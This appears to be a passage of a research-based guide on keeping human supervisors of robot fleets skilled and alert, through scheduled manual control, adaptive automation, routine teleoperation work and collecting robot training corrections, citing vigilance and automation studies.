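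Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues improved monitoring without any manual period. In their second experiment, 24 people supervised the gauge software for four 30-minute sessions. For some, the software caught a constant 56% or 88% of faults. For others, it alternated between those rates every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating software were catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those with constant software, at either rate.

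The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who always see a machine behave the same way form an opinion of it early and stop questioning it. A manual period may work partly by disturbing that opinion. If so, one that comes at the same time every day, on the same stretch of pavement, might gradually lose its effect. No employer would deliberately make robots less reliable for half the shift, but one could easily vary the place and task of the manual periods.

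### Deciding when to hand control back

The fixed schedule in the 1996 experiment worked without measuring the operator. However, it will sometimes interrupt an operator who is alert and do nothing for one who drifted off half an hour earlier. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), a companion to the report with the gauge task, discusses several triggers that might work better.

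A performance trigger returns control when the operator's results get worse. It adapts to the individual, but acts only after she has started to do badly. It also needs a steady supply of results, and Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues warn that operators of highly automated systems may make too few responses to measure. In the example fleet of 200 delivery robots, each of the four operators handles about five requests an hour, so one slow answer in an hour could easily mean only that the case was difficult.

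Events can also trigger a handover. For instance, a robot might hand control to the operator whenever it reaches a wide, empty stretch of pavement. The handover then happens in a safe place, but the operator may not need the practice at that moment.

Brain signals might reveal a lapse in vigilance before it affects an operator's work. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, built a trigger based on such signals and tested it on 14 professional air traffic controllers. In two 45-minute scenarios, the controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport while software did nearly all the work. Electrodes on their heads recorded brain signals, which a program calibrated to each person turned into a vigilance score.

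In one scenario, the software stayed at its highest level of automation. In the other, it checked the controllers' vigilance scores every five minutes and lowered the level of automation if vigilance had been mostly low. The controllers then had to manage some of the traffic themselves, answer questions about it and respond to warnings about neglected aircraft. When their scores recovered, the software took over the work again.

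The average vigilance score fell by 50% between the first and last five minutes with full automation throughout, but by only 21% with the trigger. With the trigger, the controllers also spent less time in the low-vigilance state (39% of the scenario instead of 60%) and looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner.

Whether they would have handled an emergency better is unknown. The software solved nearly everything by itself, which left the researchers with no performance to measure. Their main evidence is the same score that operated the trigger, so it would be more convincing if a separate test had confirmed it. (The eye movements help a little here.)

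The study also doesn't show that the timing mattered. The controllers might have stayed just as alert if they had been given work back at random times. Di Flumeri and colleagues expect random returns to be less effective but did not test them. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, had already used a design that can answer this question. Some participants control the switching with their own brain signals, while each person in a "yoked" group gets the switches that somebody else's signals produced. Both groups do the same amount of manual work, and differ only in whether its timing is matched to the person doing it. An employer thinking of buying such a system should ask the supplier for this comparison. Until one shows a clear benefit, it is hard to justify making staff wear electrodes for a whole shift,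 or the intrusion of an employer reading their brain signals.

The operator could also decide for herself when to take control, which would let her avoid a handover in the middle of something. But if her mind has wandered, she may not notice that she needs a change, and the simulator pilots whose minds wandered during automated approaches did not use their spare time well. A fixed schedule that she can postpone by a few minutes would give her regular prompts while letting her finish what she is doing, and it would take very little work to build.

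### Giving an overloaded operator more automation

Adaptive automation can also take work away from a person, which is often called adaptive aiding. Much of the favourable evidence for adaptive automation comes from adaptive aiding, so a designer who wants to give work to underused operators can't rely on that evidence.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested automated aid in a simulated military reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets seen from an uninhabited aircraft, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and reported when an icon moved on a map. If the share of icon movements a participant noticed fell below a threshold, the system switched on software that recognised the targets automatically.

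Participants noticed more changes and had a lower workload with this arrangement than when they did everything by hand or when target recognition was switched on regardless of their performance. The experiment is good evidence for relieving busy people at the right moment, but not for giving idle people extra work, because the participants always had enough to do.

The aiding experiment also exposes a danger in performance triggers. When detection was poor, the 2009 system took work away, while the system for the performance-triggered group of 1996 gave the person more. Both responses made sense because the experimenters knew what situation they had created. In a real control room, an operator may miss a stuck robot because she has been bored for 40 minutes or because she is already dealing with two others. If the system treats the second case as boredom and gives her a robot to drive, it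 will make things worse. It therefore needs to check how many requests she has open before responding to poor performance.

### Whether the switching itself does harm

Each return involves two changes of control, and people might lose track of things at either one. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues looked for this effect in 24 non-pilots. Participants did tracking, gauge monitoring and fuel management by hand for ten minutes. Software took over one of the three tasks for the next ten minutes, and then participants did all three by hand again. They went through this sequence four times.

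While software handled one task, people initially did better at the others, but the advantage faded with practice. When they took back the automated task, they did it about as well as before, so the experiment found no lasting harm from switching. But the test was not very sensitive. According to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, only six people had any given task automated, and another six formed a control group. Differences between individuals could have hidden a small decline, and ten minutes is very little time to forget how to do a task.

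Earlier research counted ten minutes as a short cycle. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, thought this was much too long to reveal the problems that rapid switching might cause in a fighter aircraft. They had six pilots do a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while the pilots also managed fuel and watched gauges. They concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

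Their tracking results don't obviously support that conclusion. The pilots tracked most accurately with 15-second cycles and significantly worse with 60-second ones. Cycle length made no difference to their tracking in the first 15 seconds after each takeover, so the extra error in the 60-second condition must have built up later. That looks more like attention moving to the other tasks than like disruption from the switch. The experiment also had no condition without switching, so it can't measure how much a switch harms performance.

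Scallen and colleagues point out that control could switch back and forth repeatedly if workload triggers the handovers. A system might take a task away from an overloaded pilot and return it when the load falls, but the effort of resuming the task would push the load over the limit again. A trigger for bored robot operators could cause the reverse problem, since a minute of driving may raise the vigilance score enough to end the driving. The remedy is to set a minimum length for each period, such as the five minutes between decisions in the air traffic control study.

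Going without practice for a long time is probably a bigger risk than switching. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people share a simulated control task with a computer in various ways. Performance under normal conditions improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people recovered less well from automation failures if they had not been doing so themselves. If that holds for robots, an operator who approves routes all day is less ready for a takeover than one who sometimes drives.

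A larger experiment with 204 students supports this in part. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task in which software dealt correctly with 24 of 30 potential conflicts between aircraft. The software resolved these conflicts itself for half the students, but only highlighted aircraft that might conflict for the others, who had to decide whether to act. When the software missed a conflict, the students with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to resolve it. They were just as likely to resolve it eventually, and they raised fewer false alarms.

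Neither experiment moved people back and forth between levels of automation during the work. The experiments show that people who do more of the task can respond better to failures, but not whether doing it for ten minutes in every hour is enough to gain that advantage. Twelve seconds could matter a great deal for a robot at a road crossing and hardly at all for one on a quiet pavement.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how hard they were working and how tired they felt. When a student's workload was one point above her average on a ten-point scale, her odds of catching the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of about 1.75. For tiredness, the factor was 1.4. An earlier study by the same team did not find the workload effect, so the exact figures may not replicate. But the direction of the effects is plausible, and it suggests that a tired operator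 may need a rest more than ten minutes at the controls.

### Hand-flying and manual train driving

Airlines already use a form of Bainbridge's remedy. Pilots sometimes disconnect the autopilot on an ordinary flight and fly part of the climb or approach by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to hand-fly, particularly when workload is low.

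The arrangement depends on conditions that a robot control room may lack. An airliner has a second pilot, who watches the instruments while the first one flies. The pilots choose when to take control, and they usually know what the aircraft is doing because they have followed the flight since before take-off. A pooled operator who receives a random robot for practice has no colleague beside her and does not know what the robot was just doing.

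Some metro railways have their drivers occasionally drive by hand on lines where the train normally drives itself. On the automated lines of the London Underground, a driver can control the train's speed and braking while a separate protection system still enforces the speed limit. Robot designers could divide control in a similar way, letting the operator steer while the robot keeps its collision detection and the ability to stop. The operator could then practise on a working robot without being its only safeguard.

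These arrangements show that organisations can fit manual practice into normal service. But airlines and railways adopted them as working rules rather than as trials with a comparison group, so they don't establish how much practice people need.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) examined which skills pilots lose when they mostly supervise automation. They graded 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position. Others were unsure which navigation step came next or failed to recognise that an instrument had stopped working.

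Pilots who had more thoughts unrelated to flying while the automation was on tended to do worse at these thinking tasks. So pilots may be able to maintain some of the skill by closely following what the automation does, although a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for that.

The results agree with the general claim that motor skills outlast cognitive ones. An operator would therefore probably get more from working out where a robot is after its map has gone wrong than from steering it down an empty corridor. However, an operator with three weeks' training might lose her feel for the controls too, because that skill is much less established than an airline pilot's. Pilots learn to fly by hand over many hours before they start to rely on automation, and most of them still land the aircraft themselves.

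### Setting up returns in a robot fleet

No trial described here used a robot fleet, so the following choices are starting points for an employer to check against its own results.

The operator should get back the task she will have to perform or supervise in an emergency. In the 1996 experiment, people practised the same engine task whose failures they later caught. If her job is to notice robots with a wrong position estimate, she should spend the manual period locating a robot from its camera and a map, with the estimate hidden. For staff who can only advise, the software could hide its proposal until they have made theirs.

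Operators could also practise on the kinds of request that vehicles now rarely need to send. At Motional, for example, unusual static obstacles are now only a small part of the remote work. A company in that position could still send its operators some of the cases that its vehicles have learned to handle. The operator would choose a way round the obstacle, and the vehicle would compare her choice with its own plan before moving. She would practise her judgement on a real scene, and the vehicle's software would catch most of her mistakes. The passengers would be delayed briefly and might wonder why the car had stopped.

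Ten minutes is the best-supported length for a manual period intended to improve monitoring. Five minutes produced no lasting benefit in Jones's experiment, though nobody has compared the two lengths directly. There is no comparable figure for skill practice. An operator might need only one good attempt at a difficult recovery each shift, which could take three minutes or twenty. The employer should count attempts at the skill rather than minutes, because ten minutes of easy driving may include none.

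How often to return control also depends on the purpose. Under the 1996 pattern, an operator would work manually for ten minutes after every 40 minutes of automation, or about 96 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Bainbridge's short period once a shift might take ten minutes in total, but an employer that chooses it to save time shouldn't expect it to keep operators alert in the afternoon. Waiting 40 minutes for the first return is hard to defend because participants were missing failures well before then, so 20 minutes would be a more sensible starting point.

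Giving operators regular practice at manual control is easier when robots announce their failures. A healthy robot can usually resume its task at the press of a button, so the operator can stop practising when another robot reports a failure. This doesn't work if the robot can't resume from where the operator leaves it, for example with an arm halfway into a shelf, or if the operator also has to monitor other robots.

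The system should warn the operator before returning control to her, and it should not switch until she accepts. She needs time to see where the robot is, where it has been and what it is carrying. If she doesn't respond, the robot should continue by itself and the system should offer the practice later. Her display should always show clearly who is in control. In the study by Scallen and colleagues, the tracking display changed its appearance whenever control switched, so that the pilots always knew who had it.

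A notice inviting the operator to take control can make them miss a change elsewhere. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser describe an earlier experiment by Durlach in which people watching a military map display detected 79% of changes in icon position under ordinary conditions, but only 37% when a distraction, such as a window closing, occurred at the same moment. A flashing invitation to drive robot 12 could likewise keep the operator from noticing that robot 31 has just rolled into the road. An unobtrusive notice at the edge of the screen is safer, and the system should hold it back while any other robot is in an uncertain state.

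Returning control to the operator would sometimes be unsafe however much warning she got. She shouldn't take over for practice while a robot is crossing a road, moving among children or lifting something that could fall on someone. She also shouldn't do so over a poor network connection, because delay makes steering harder and could leave her unable to stop the robot in time. The system should cancel all practice when requests start to arrive in a batch, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. It should also never give an operator a robot that is already in difficulty and label it practice, because she needs to know that the takeover is real.

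For fast or heavy machines, there may be no suitable moment to hand back control. A remote operator can't safely practise on a lorry on a motorway, even if she has a steering wheel. She can practise on a simulator instead, which is Bainbridge's alternative. With a simulated robot, an instructor can also introduce faults that don't occur when a healthy robot is in normal service, such as a wrong map or a frozen camera. These faults would test the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues found to be weakest.

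## Giving operators routine remote tasks between emergencies

An operator who practises on a robot that doesn't need help produces nothing extra. Her employer can instead give her remote work that somebody has to do, such as steering robots into lifts or moving parcels with a remote arm. This gives her practice and a change of activity, and the value of the work covers part of her wage. However, employers tend to pick whatever work is available, and it may have little in common with an emergency takeover. It also takes her attention away from the robots working on their own.

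### From hard steps to desk work

This table sorts the possible tasks by how closely they resemble a takeover, with the closest at the top.

| Routine work | Example | Practice at control | Practice at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned teleoperation of hard steps | Steering a delivery robot into a lift | Yes, on the difficult parts | Some |
| Whole jobs done remotely | Driving a hire car to a customer | A lot, most of it easy | Little |
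| Remote assistance requests | Approving a route around bin bags | None | Yes, if the cases vary |
| Fleet administration | Sending robots to charge | None | A little |
| Unrelated desk work | Answering customers' emails | None | None |

In a job with a planned hard step, the robot works by itself until it reaches a part that it does badly, then stops. The operator joins partway through the job, works out where the robot is and what it is carrying, does the step and hands control back. An emergency takeover follows the same sequence, and differs mainly in that something has gone wrong and the operator doesn't know it is coming.

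Doing whole jobs gives an operator far more time at the controls. But because she is with the robot from the start, she never has to make sense of a scene she has just joined, which is the hardest part of a takeover for a pooled operator.

For staff who can only advise, remote assistance requests are milder versions of the fallback duty. *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Nick and Deml, 2025) describes an experiment designed to compare three ways of helping a vehicle: placing waypoints for it, drawing its path, and correcting what it has perceived. An operator who spends all day approving the vehicle's own proposals practises none of these. An employer can't create more genuine requests at will. It can take on another site's requests or set its robots to request help at a lower level of uncertainty, though each extra request briefly stops a robot.

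Fleet administration includes changing routes, keeping to a timetable, checking batteries, answering passengers and sending staff to a vehicle on the street. Wolf and colleagues give most of this work to a separate fleet manager. They cite Dix and colleagues, who argue that one person can't support a vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time because building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. Wolf and colleagues accept that one person could in theory hold both roles, particularly in a small fleet, and that a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator at that moment.

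An operator can alternate between administration and fallback duty, but when she takes over a robot, she should hand the administration to someone else or let it wait. Knowing which streets are closed and which robots are running late might help her understand a request faster. But Wolf and colleagues doubt whether an overview of the fleet gives enough situation awareness even for a quick intervention, such as ordering a vehicle to stop.

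Desk work unrelated to the robots can help operators only by keeping them alert. It is cheap and often easy to drop, and it may be all an employer needs where operators are notified of failures and the skills required are simple.

### Household robots, container cranes and hire cars

1X, a maker of humanoid robots, sells teleoperation by appointment. Its $20,000 household robot, NEO, is meant to do chores by itself. Owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't yet know, according to the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The Expert wears a virtual-reality headset and holds two motion controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The sessions also help train the robot.

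When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in October 2025, a person controlled it in every task (Fortune, 2025). In an early press trial with a human at the controls, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The Journal's operator was in another room of the same building, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), so the test can't show how well remote control works over a long-distance connection. In autumn 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described deliveries to homes as company plans, not evidence of widespread use.

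It is unclear whether 1X's Experts hold fallback duty. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes an Expert who supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times. Smartmania adds that Experts are US-based employees who can connect only during a session the owner has booked, and only after the owner lets them in. Under those rules, an Expert couldn't rescue a robot that got stuck overnight unless the owner woke up and let them in.

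Two 1X job adverts combine several duties, but neither mentions waiting for a robot to fail and taking it over. *Robot Operator (Part-time)* offers 12-hour weekend shifts recording training data, with a later move to supporting customers in their homes, some of it apparently in person. *Senior Operator, Data Collection (Day Shift)*, at $36 to $46 an hour, adds monitoring the robots and writing up faults with timestamps, images and an account of the task. Writing up faults is useful practice at diagnosis.

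Automated container terminals come much closer to a blended job. Their yard cranes stack containers without a driver. At many terminals, a remote operator takes over for the last few metres when a crane lowers a container onto a lorry, because lorries stop in slightly different places and the lorry driver may be nearby. Operators in the same control room also handle exceptions, such as a crane that can't grip a container properly. An operator typically serves several cranes in turn, using the same desk, cameras and joysticks for routine lifts and exceptions.

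Remote crane operators hold both duties, and the steady arrival of lorries gives them regular practice. Crane makers and terminals describe this arrangement but have not compared these operators with ones who only wait for faults. Their accounts show that the combined job is workable, but not how much it helps operators stay sharp. Cranes are also an easy case because they run on rails in a restricted area and can usually stop with the load hanging until an operator can help.

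The routine work may not last, because crane makers also offer systems that place containers on lorries automatically. If a terminal buys one, its operators will handle only exceptions and lose their most regular practice.

The German company Vay uses remote drivers for whole jobs. In Las Vegas, they deliver empty hire cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. When a customer has finished, a remote driver takes the car away. These drivers spend their working time judging distances through cameras and allowing for network delay, so they are among the most practised teleoperators.

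Vay's remote drivers don't hold fallback duty as part of this service, because the car has no self-driving system to take over from. A person drives it the whole way, either remotely or from the driver's seat. A Vay driver couldn't easily take on emergencies as well, because someone steering a car through traffic can't turn to another vehicle until she has parked. A robotaxi company might still learn from Vay, since remote drivers between trips would make a well-practised reserve.

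### Being occupied on a long, quiet shift

Missy Cummings and her colleagues at MIT ran the best-known experiments on people who have very little to do while supervising unmanned vehicles. For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software did the scheduling, sometimes imperfectly, and needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

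Participants were distracted almost half the time. The top performer was attentive for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but switched his attention back to the vehicles at regular intervals, and he scored only 1% lower. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. MIT News reported that operators in the study were less bored and performed better with a little distraction.

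That summary goes further than the figures do. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, put average distraction in the earlier study at about 44%. Someone who was distracted for a little over a third of the session was therefore more attentive than average. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, found that people who gave the vehicles more of their undivided attention performed better. The safer conclusion is that some people can look away for long periods without losing much. (Even the second-best performer's figure is uncertain, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues give it as about 45%.)

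Reaction times are more encouraging for operators who wait for an alert. Cummings and colleagues report that people generally reacted faster to system-generated events as the four hours went on, although they found it increasingly hard to keep their attention on the vehicles. They may just have been getting better at using the simulator, but the result still suggests that losing focus doesn't necessarily prevent a good response to a clear signal.

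Hart also found that people with too little to do made work for themselves. They drifted towards a similar level of activity whatever the required workload, and it was well above what the mission needed. The busier people were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with the software that tracked the targets. The monitors in the Coventry simulation who micromanaged when they had only three vehicles did something similar. An idle operator may therefore interfere with robots that are doing fine, and useful work elsewhere could reduce that risk as well as her boredom.

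The follow-up by Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether prompts could produce the regular switching that had worked well for the second-best performer. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes sounded at a rate that slowly rose and fell in a cycle. The students could read, eat, talk to one another and use their laptops. The task required only 2.1% of their time, or about five minutes per session, but they spent 14.6%, or about 35 minutes, working with the interface.

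The chimes made no significant difference to performance. Some participants found them confusing because they were already watching the vehicles and didn't know how they were supposed to respond. Only the most distracted participant seemed to follow the rhythm. He performed above the group average with the chimes and below it without them, but one person's results are very weak evidence for the design.

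These nine students were also unusually attentive. They were distracted only 12% of the time, and most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored. They were paid $400, with a $250 gift card for the best performer, and had only two sessions to complete. By the second session they were already less attentive, and several said they no longer needed to watch as much to feel that the mission was going well. An operator in her second year would probably behave more like the earlier participants.

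Participants in both experiments had snacks, books and laptops to distract them, but no routine work. They could ignore these distractions at any time without keeping a customer waiting. The experiments support the idea that operators don't always need to give a quiet shift their undivided attention. They don't show that remote parcel sorting would keep an operator alert, or that she would leave it for an emergency as readily as she would put down a book.

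Researchers also disagree about why people lose vigilance when supervising automation, and the cause affects how routine work can be expected to help. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast two views. Hancock blames the displays typical of laboratory studies, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself raises the risk, however good the display, because it turns an active controller into a monitor. If Hancock is right, routine work that gives the operator real choices addresses the cause directly. If Warm and colleagues are right, she will lose vigilance again whenever she returns to monitoring, and routine work helps mainly by reducing the time she spends on it.

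### Missing a failure while busy

The evidence against keeping monitors busy comes from experiments on people who had to notice failures for themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, used the flight task with tracking, fuel management and an automated engine display. By "complacency" they meant checking a trusted machine too rarely. When people did the tracking and fuel management by hand and the engine software's reliability stayed constant, they caught only about a third of the failures it missed. In a second experiment, people only monitored the engine software. They caught nearly all of its failures, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or varied.

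Those participants had frequent failures to find, but failures in a good fleet are rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested much rarer failures in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, giving each of 36 people one failure per 30-minute session. Those who monitored the engine software while also doing a tracking task and managing fuel caught 58% of the failures, compared with 88% for those who only monitored the software.

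If those rates held in a fleet, busy operators would miss 42 of every 100 silent failures and undistracted ones would miss 12. The sample is small for such exact estimates, since the 36 people were divided between three tasks and each session gave only one pass-or-fail result. But the difference is in the same direction as in the 1993 result.

Automation is partly responsible for the missed faults. In the 1996 experiment, people with all three tasks were better at noticing engine faults when no software was managing the engine, even though they had the same number of displays to watch. They seem to have looked more often at the display that needed them to act and less often at the automated one. Similarly, an operator steering a robot arm will look more at the arm than at a video feed in which nothing has happened all morning.

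Differences between the jobs can explain why these results seem to contradict the MIT studies. The MIT participants had four hours to find a few targets, so a minute's delay mattered little, and the system generated many of the events they had to answer. They could also look away when they liked. Tracking in the flight simulator needed almost continuous attention, and an unnoticed engine fault soon counted as a miss. An activity that the operator can put down whenever she chooses interferes with monitoring much less than one in which her performance suffers if she looks away.

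The length of the session also matters. In the 1996 experiment's thirty-minute sessions, people who only monitored the engine did as well in the last ten minutes as in the first ten, while people with all three tasks got worse. After three hours, people with only the monitoring task might catch far fewer than 88%, and a busy operator might then do better than a bored one. None of these experiments compared the two over a whole shift, so an employer can't assume that the busy operator ever does as well.

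The single-task group also had a fairly rich display to watch. A third group in the same experiment had a simple visual vigilance task, and its performance did decline within the half hour. An operator who watches a status light is more like that third group, while one who follows several robots through a busy shopping street is more like the engine monitors.

Giving operators routine work between requests is reasonable when robots signal their own failures. The main drawback is the time operators need to stop one task and understand another. When operators have to notice failures themselves, an employer should assume that routine work makes them miss more failures until its own tests show otherwise.

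Most fleets fall between these cases, because robots that usually alert an operator when they need help sometimes fail silently. Checking the robots could itself be a routine task. In the example fleet of 200 delivery robots, an operator could open each robot's camera in turn and compare the view with the robot's reported position. At ten seconds per robot, one round takes about 33 minutes. If the team does a round every hour, a robot stuck facing a hedge will stay there for an hour at most, provided the operator recognises the problem when checking it. This would be too slow for a robot in a road, but far better than waiting for somebody to notice by chance.

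Such a round might also suit the operator better than continuous watching, because she makes a decision every few seconds, sees a new scene with each robot, and can stop at any point. The work could still become mechanical after a week of finding nothing, so the employer might include recordings of past failures and tell operators that it does so.

### Choosing the work

Routine work should use the same joystick, cameras and screen layout, with the same network delay, that the operator will have in an emergency. Practice with a parcel arm does little for someone who has to reverse a delivery robot off a kerb. Nearly identical controls may be worse than plainly different ones, because the operator will act from habit. If a button opens the gripper on one robot and releases the brake on another, an operator will eventually press it on the wrong robot.

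It is also better if the routine work uses the same robots as the emergency work. An operator who regularly steers them into lifts learns how wide they are, how they respond to the controls and which sensors struggle with glass doors, and she can use that knowledge when one gets stuck. Employers tend to notice that the controls are similar but overlook the robots themselves, probably because a remote workstation looks much the same whatever machine it controls. Working at the same sites helps in a similar way, since solving many problems depends partly on knowing what is usually around each corner.

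Most routine work involves too little diagnosis, because routine tasks seldom go wrong. To add some, an employer could have the operator record why she thinks a robot stopped at a hard step before she sees the software's explanation. She could also write a fault report like those 1X's senior operators write. Either would take perhaps half a minute. The employer could later compare her answer with what the engineers found, since otherwise she may repeat the same wrong guess for months.

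Routine tasks should produce something that somebody needs. The students who couldn't see a reason for the chimes found them confusing, and operators would probably soon notice if their work were invented. Laboratory studies in which interest and motivation slowed the decline in attention also support giving operators useful work. Such work is also safer from budget cuts, since a manager looking for savings will cut an exercise before a service that customers pay for. But work for a real customer is harder to interrupt. Someone who has booked a remote helper for an hour to prepare dinner will object if the helper leaves after ten minutes to free a robot stuck in a hedge.

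For the same reason, appointments should go to operators who are not counted as free at that time. The manager at least knows in advance when an appointment will make an operator unavailable, whereas a difficult job can start without warning.

Deliveries, car hire and requests for help all slow down at night, so a team that depends on them will be most idle at four in the morning, when people are sleepiest. Some of its routine work should therefore be tasks that can be saved for those hours, such as checking maps against camera images or reviewing the day's unexplained stops.

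Planned hard steps fit these requirements best, but they take up operators' time. Suppose each of the 200 delivery robots needs a person to steer it through a lift once every four hours, which takes two minutes. These 50 planned steps an hour add 100 minutes of work to the 60 minutes that failures already require. The offered load rises from 1 to about 2.7. With four operators, utilisation rises from 25% to 67%, and by the waiting formula about 38% of failures happen while all four are busy. If an operator can't leave a robot halfway into a lift, the team no longer meets its 30-second target.

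With six operators, only about 6% of failures happen when everyone is busy. If failures go to the front of the queue, most of those robots then wait less than half a minute. The fleet now has 33 robots per operator instead of 50. Each operator gets about 17 minutes of planned teleoperation an hour, in two-minute pieces, plus 10 minutes of real failures, which is a fairly good mix. The ratio fell because the robots can't use lifts without the two extra operators' help, so it would have fallen even if boredom weren't a concern.

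The software can reduce the delays further by releasing a planned step only when enough other operators are free, since a robot outside a lift can usually wait a minute. Operators would then do routine work only in quiet periods, without anyone having to decide when.

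## Rotating operators through data collection for robot training

Recording training data is another task that operators can leave for the quiet hours of the night, and some companies pay well for it. An operator can record a demonstration, in which she teleoperates a robot through a whole task, or a correction, in which she takes over when a robot goes wrong while attempting the task by itself. Corrections are much more like emergency takeovers, but the robot needs fewer of them as it learns.

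### Recording a demonstration

Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco data company Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times. He uses sensors on his hands and arms to guide mechanical arms as they pick up the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Then he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He moves the mug and changes what is on the counter, presumably so that the robot doesn't learn just one arrangement. When the arms spill coffee, he deletes the recording.

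During data collection, software records the camera images, the positions of the arms and the operator's commands many times a second. Developers then train the robot's control software to produce similar commands when the cameras show a similar scene. The first batch of recordings can be small. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm's training on each of three tasks began with 100 demonstrations, or 17 to 28 minutes of recording per task.

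When a robot trained only on clean demonstrations makes a small error, it ends up in a position that no recording covers. Its next movement is then worse, and the errors build up. Deleting recordings of spills also deletes the operators' corrections, which are the robot's examples of what to do after a spill.

### Taking over when the robot errs

The usual method for collecting corrections is human-gated DAgger. DAgger is short for dataset aggregation, and "human-gated" means that a person decides when to take over. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, used it to train a two-armed robot. It works like this:

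1. An operator records some demonstrations, and developers train a first version of the software.
2. The robot attempts the task while the operator watches.
3. When she judges that it is going wrong, she takes control and puts it right.
4. The software records what the robot's cameras showed and what she did.
5. She hands control back, and the robot carries on.
6. Developers add the new recordings to the old ones, retrain the software and return to step 2.

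Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, keep only the part of each attempt after the operator takes over. They mix these clips with the original demonstrations so that the robot keeps the skills it already had. Retraining takes less than ten minutes, so an operator could see within the same shift whether her corrections had worked. Such quick feedback, which few monitoring jobs offer, might help hold her interest.

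Corrections can also be more useful to the developer than demonstrations. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a robot trained on 20 demonstrations completed 58% of its attempts to transport an industrial part. After retraining from scratch on ten demonstrations and ten corrections, it completed 92%. These percentages appear to come from only 12 attempts each, so the gap is less certain than they suggest. The operator also spent less time at the controls, because she could return control to the robot as soon as she had fixed the mistake.

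Both teams built control arms that move with the robot while it works by itself. When the operator takes hold, her hands already match the robot's position. This makes the takeover smooth, and easier than it is for most fallback operators. For example, someone who picks up a joystick to free a delivery robot first has to work out which way its wheels are pointing.

### Which recordings resemble an emergency

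| Work | How it starts | Who spots the problem | If the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Tidy scene, robot ready | There is no problem yet | She deletes the recording and resets |
| Correction while watching | Robot going wrong, and she saw how | The operator | Somebody resets the scene |
| Correction on call | Robot going wrong, and she may not have seen how | A colleague or software | Somebody resets the scene |
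| Emergency takeover from a pool | Robot in trouble, and she saw nothing | Usually the robot's software | The robot stays stuck or does harm |

Demonstrations give the operator a lot of practice at moving the robot precisely but almost none at diagnosis, because she sets up the scene herself and nothing has gone wrong. Flores told the Los Angeles Times that the work involves critical thinking, and arranging a harder version of a task probably makes a person think about what confuses a robot. However, the operator does that thinking before the robot moves, without time pressure.

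Correcting a robot while watching it also gives operators practice in noticing mistakes, so it particularly suits those who have to catch silent failures. However, the operator watches only one robot and has seen everything that led up to the mistake.

They may also teach her to step in too early. Ankile and colleagues measured their robot's success in separate tests, partly because operators tend to intervene before a mistake becomes irreversible, and some of those attempts would have succeeded without help. An unnecessary correction does a developer little harm, but in a working fleet, unnecessary takeovers add to the offered load, as the needless handovers in the Coventry simulation would have done.

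### Giving the watching and the steering to different people

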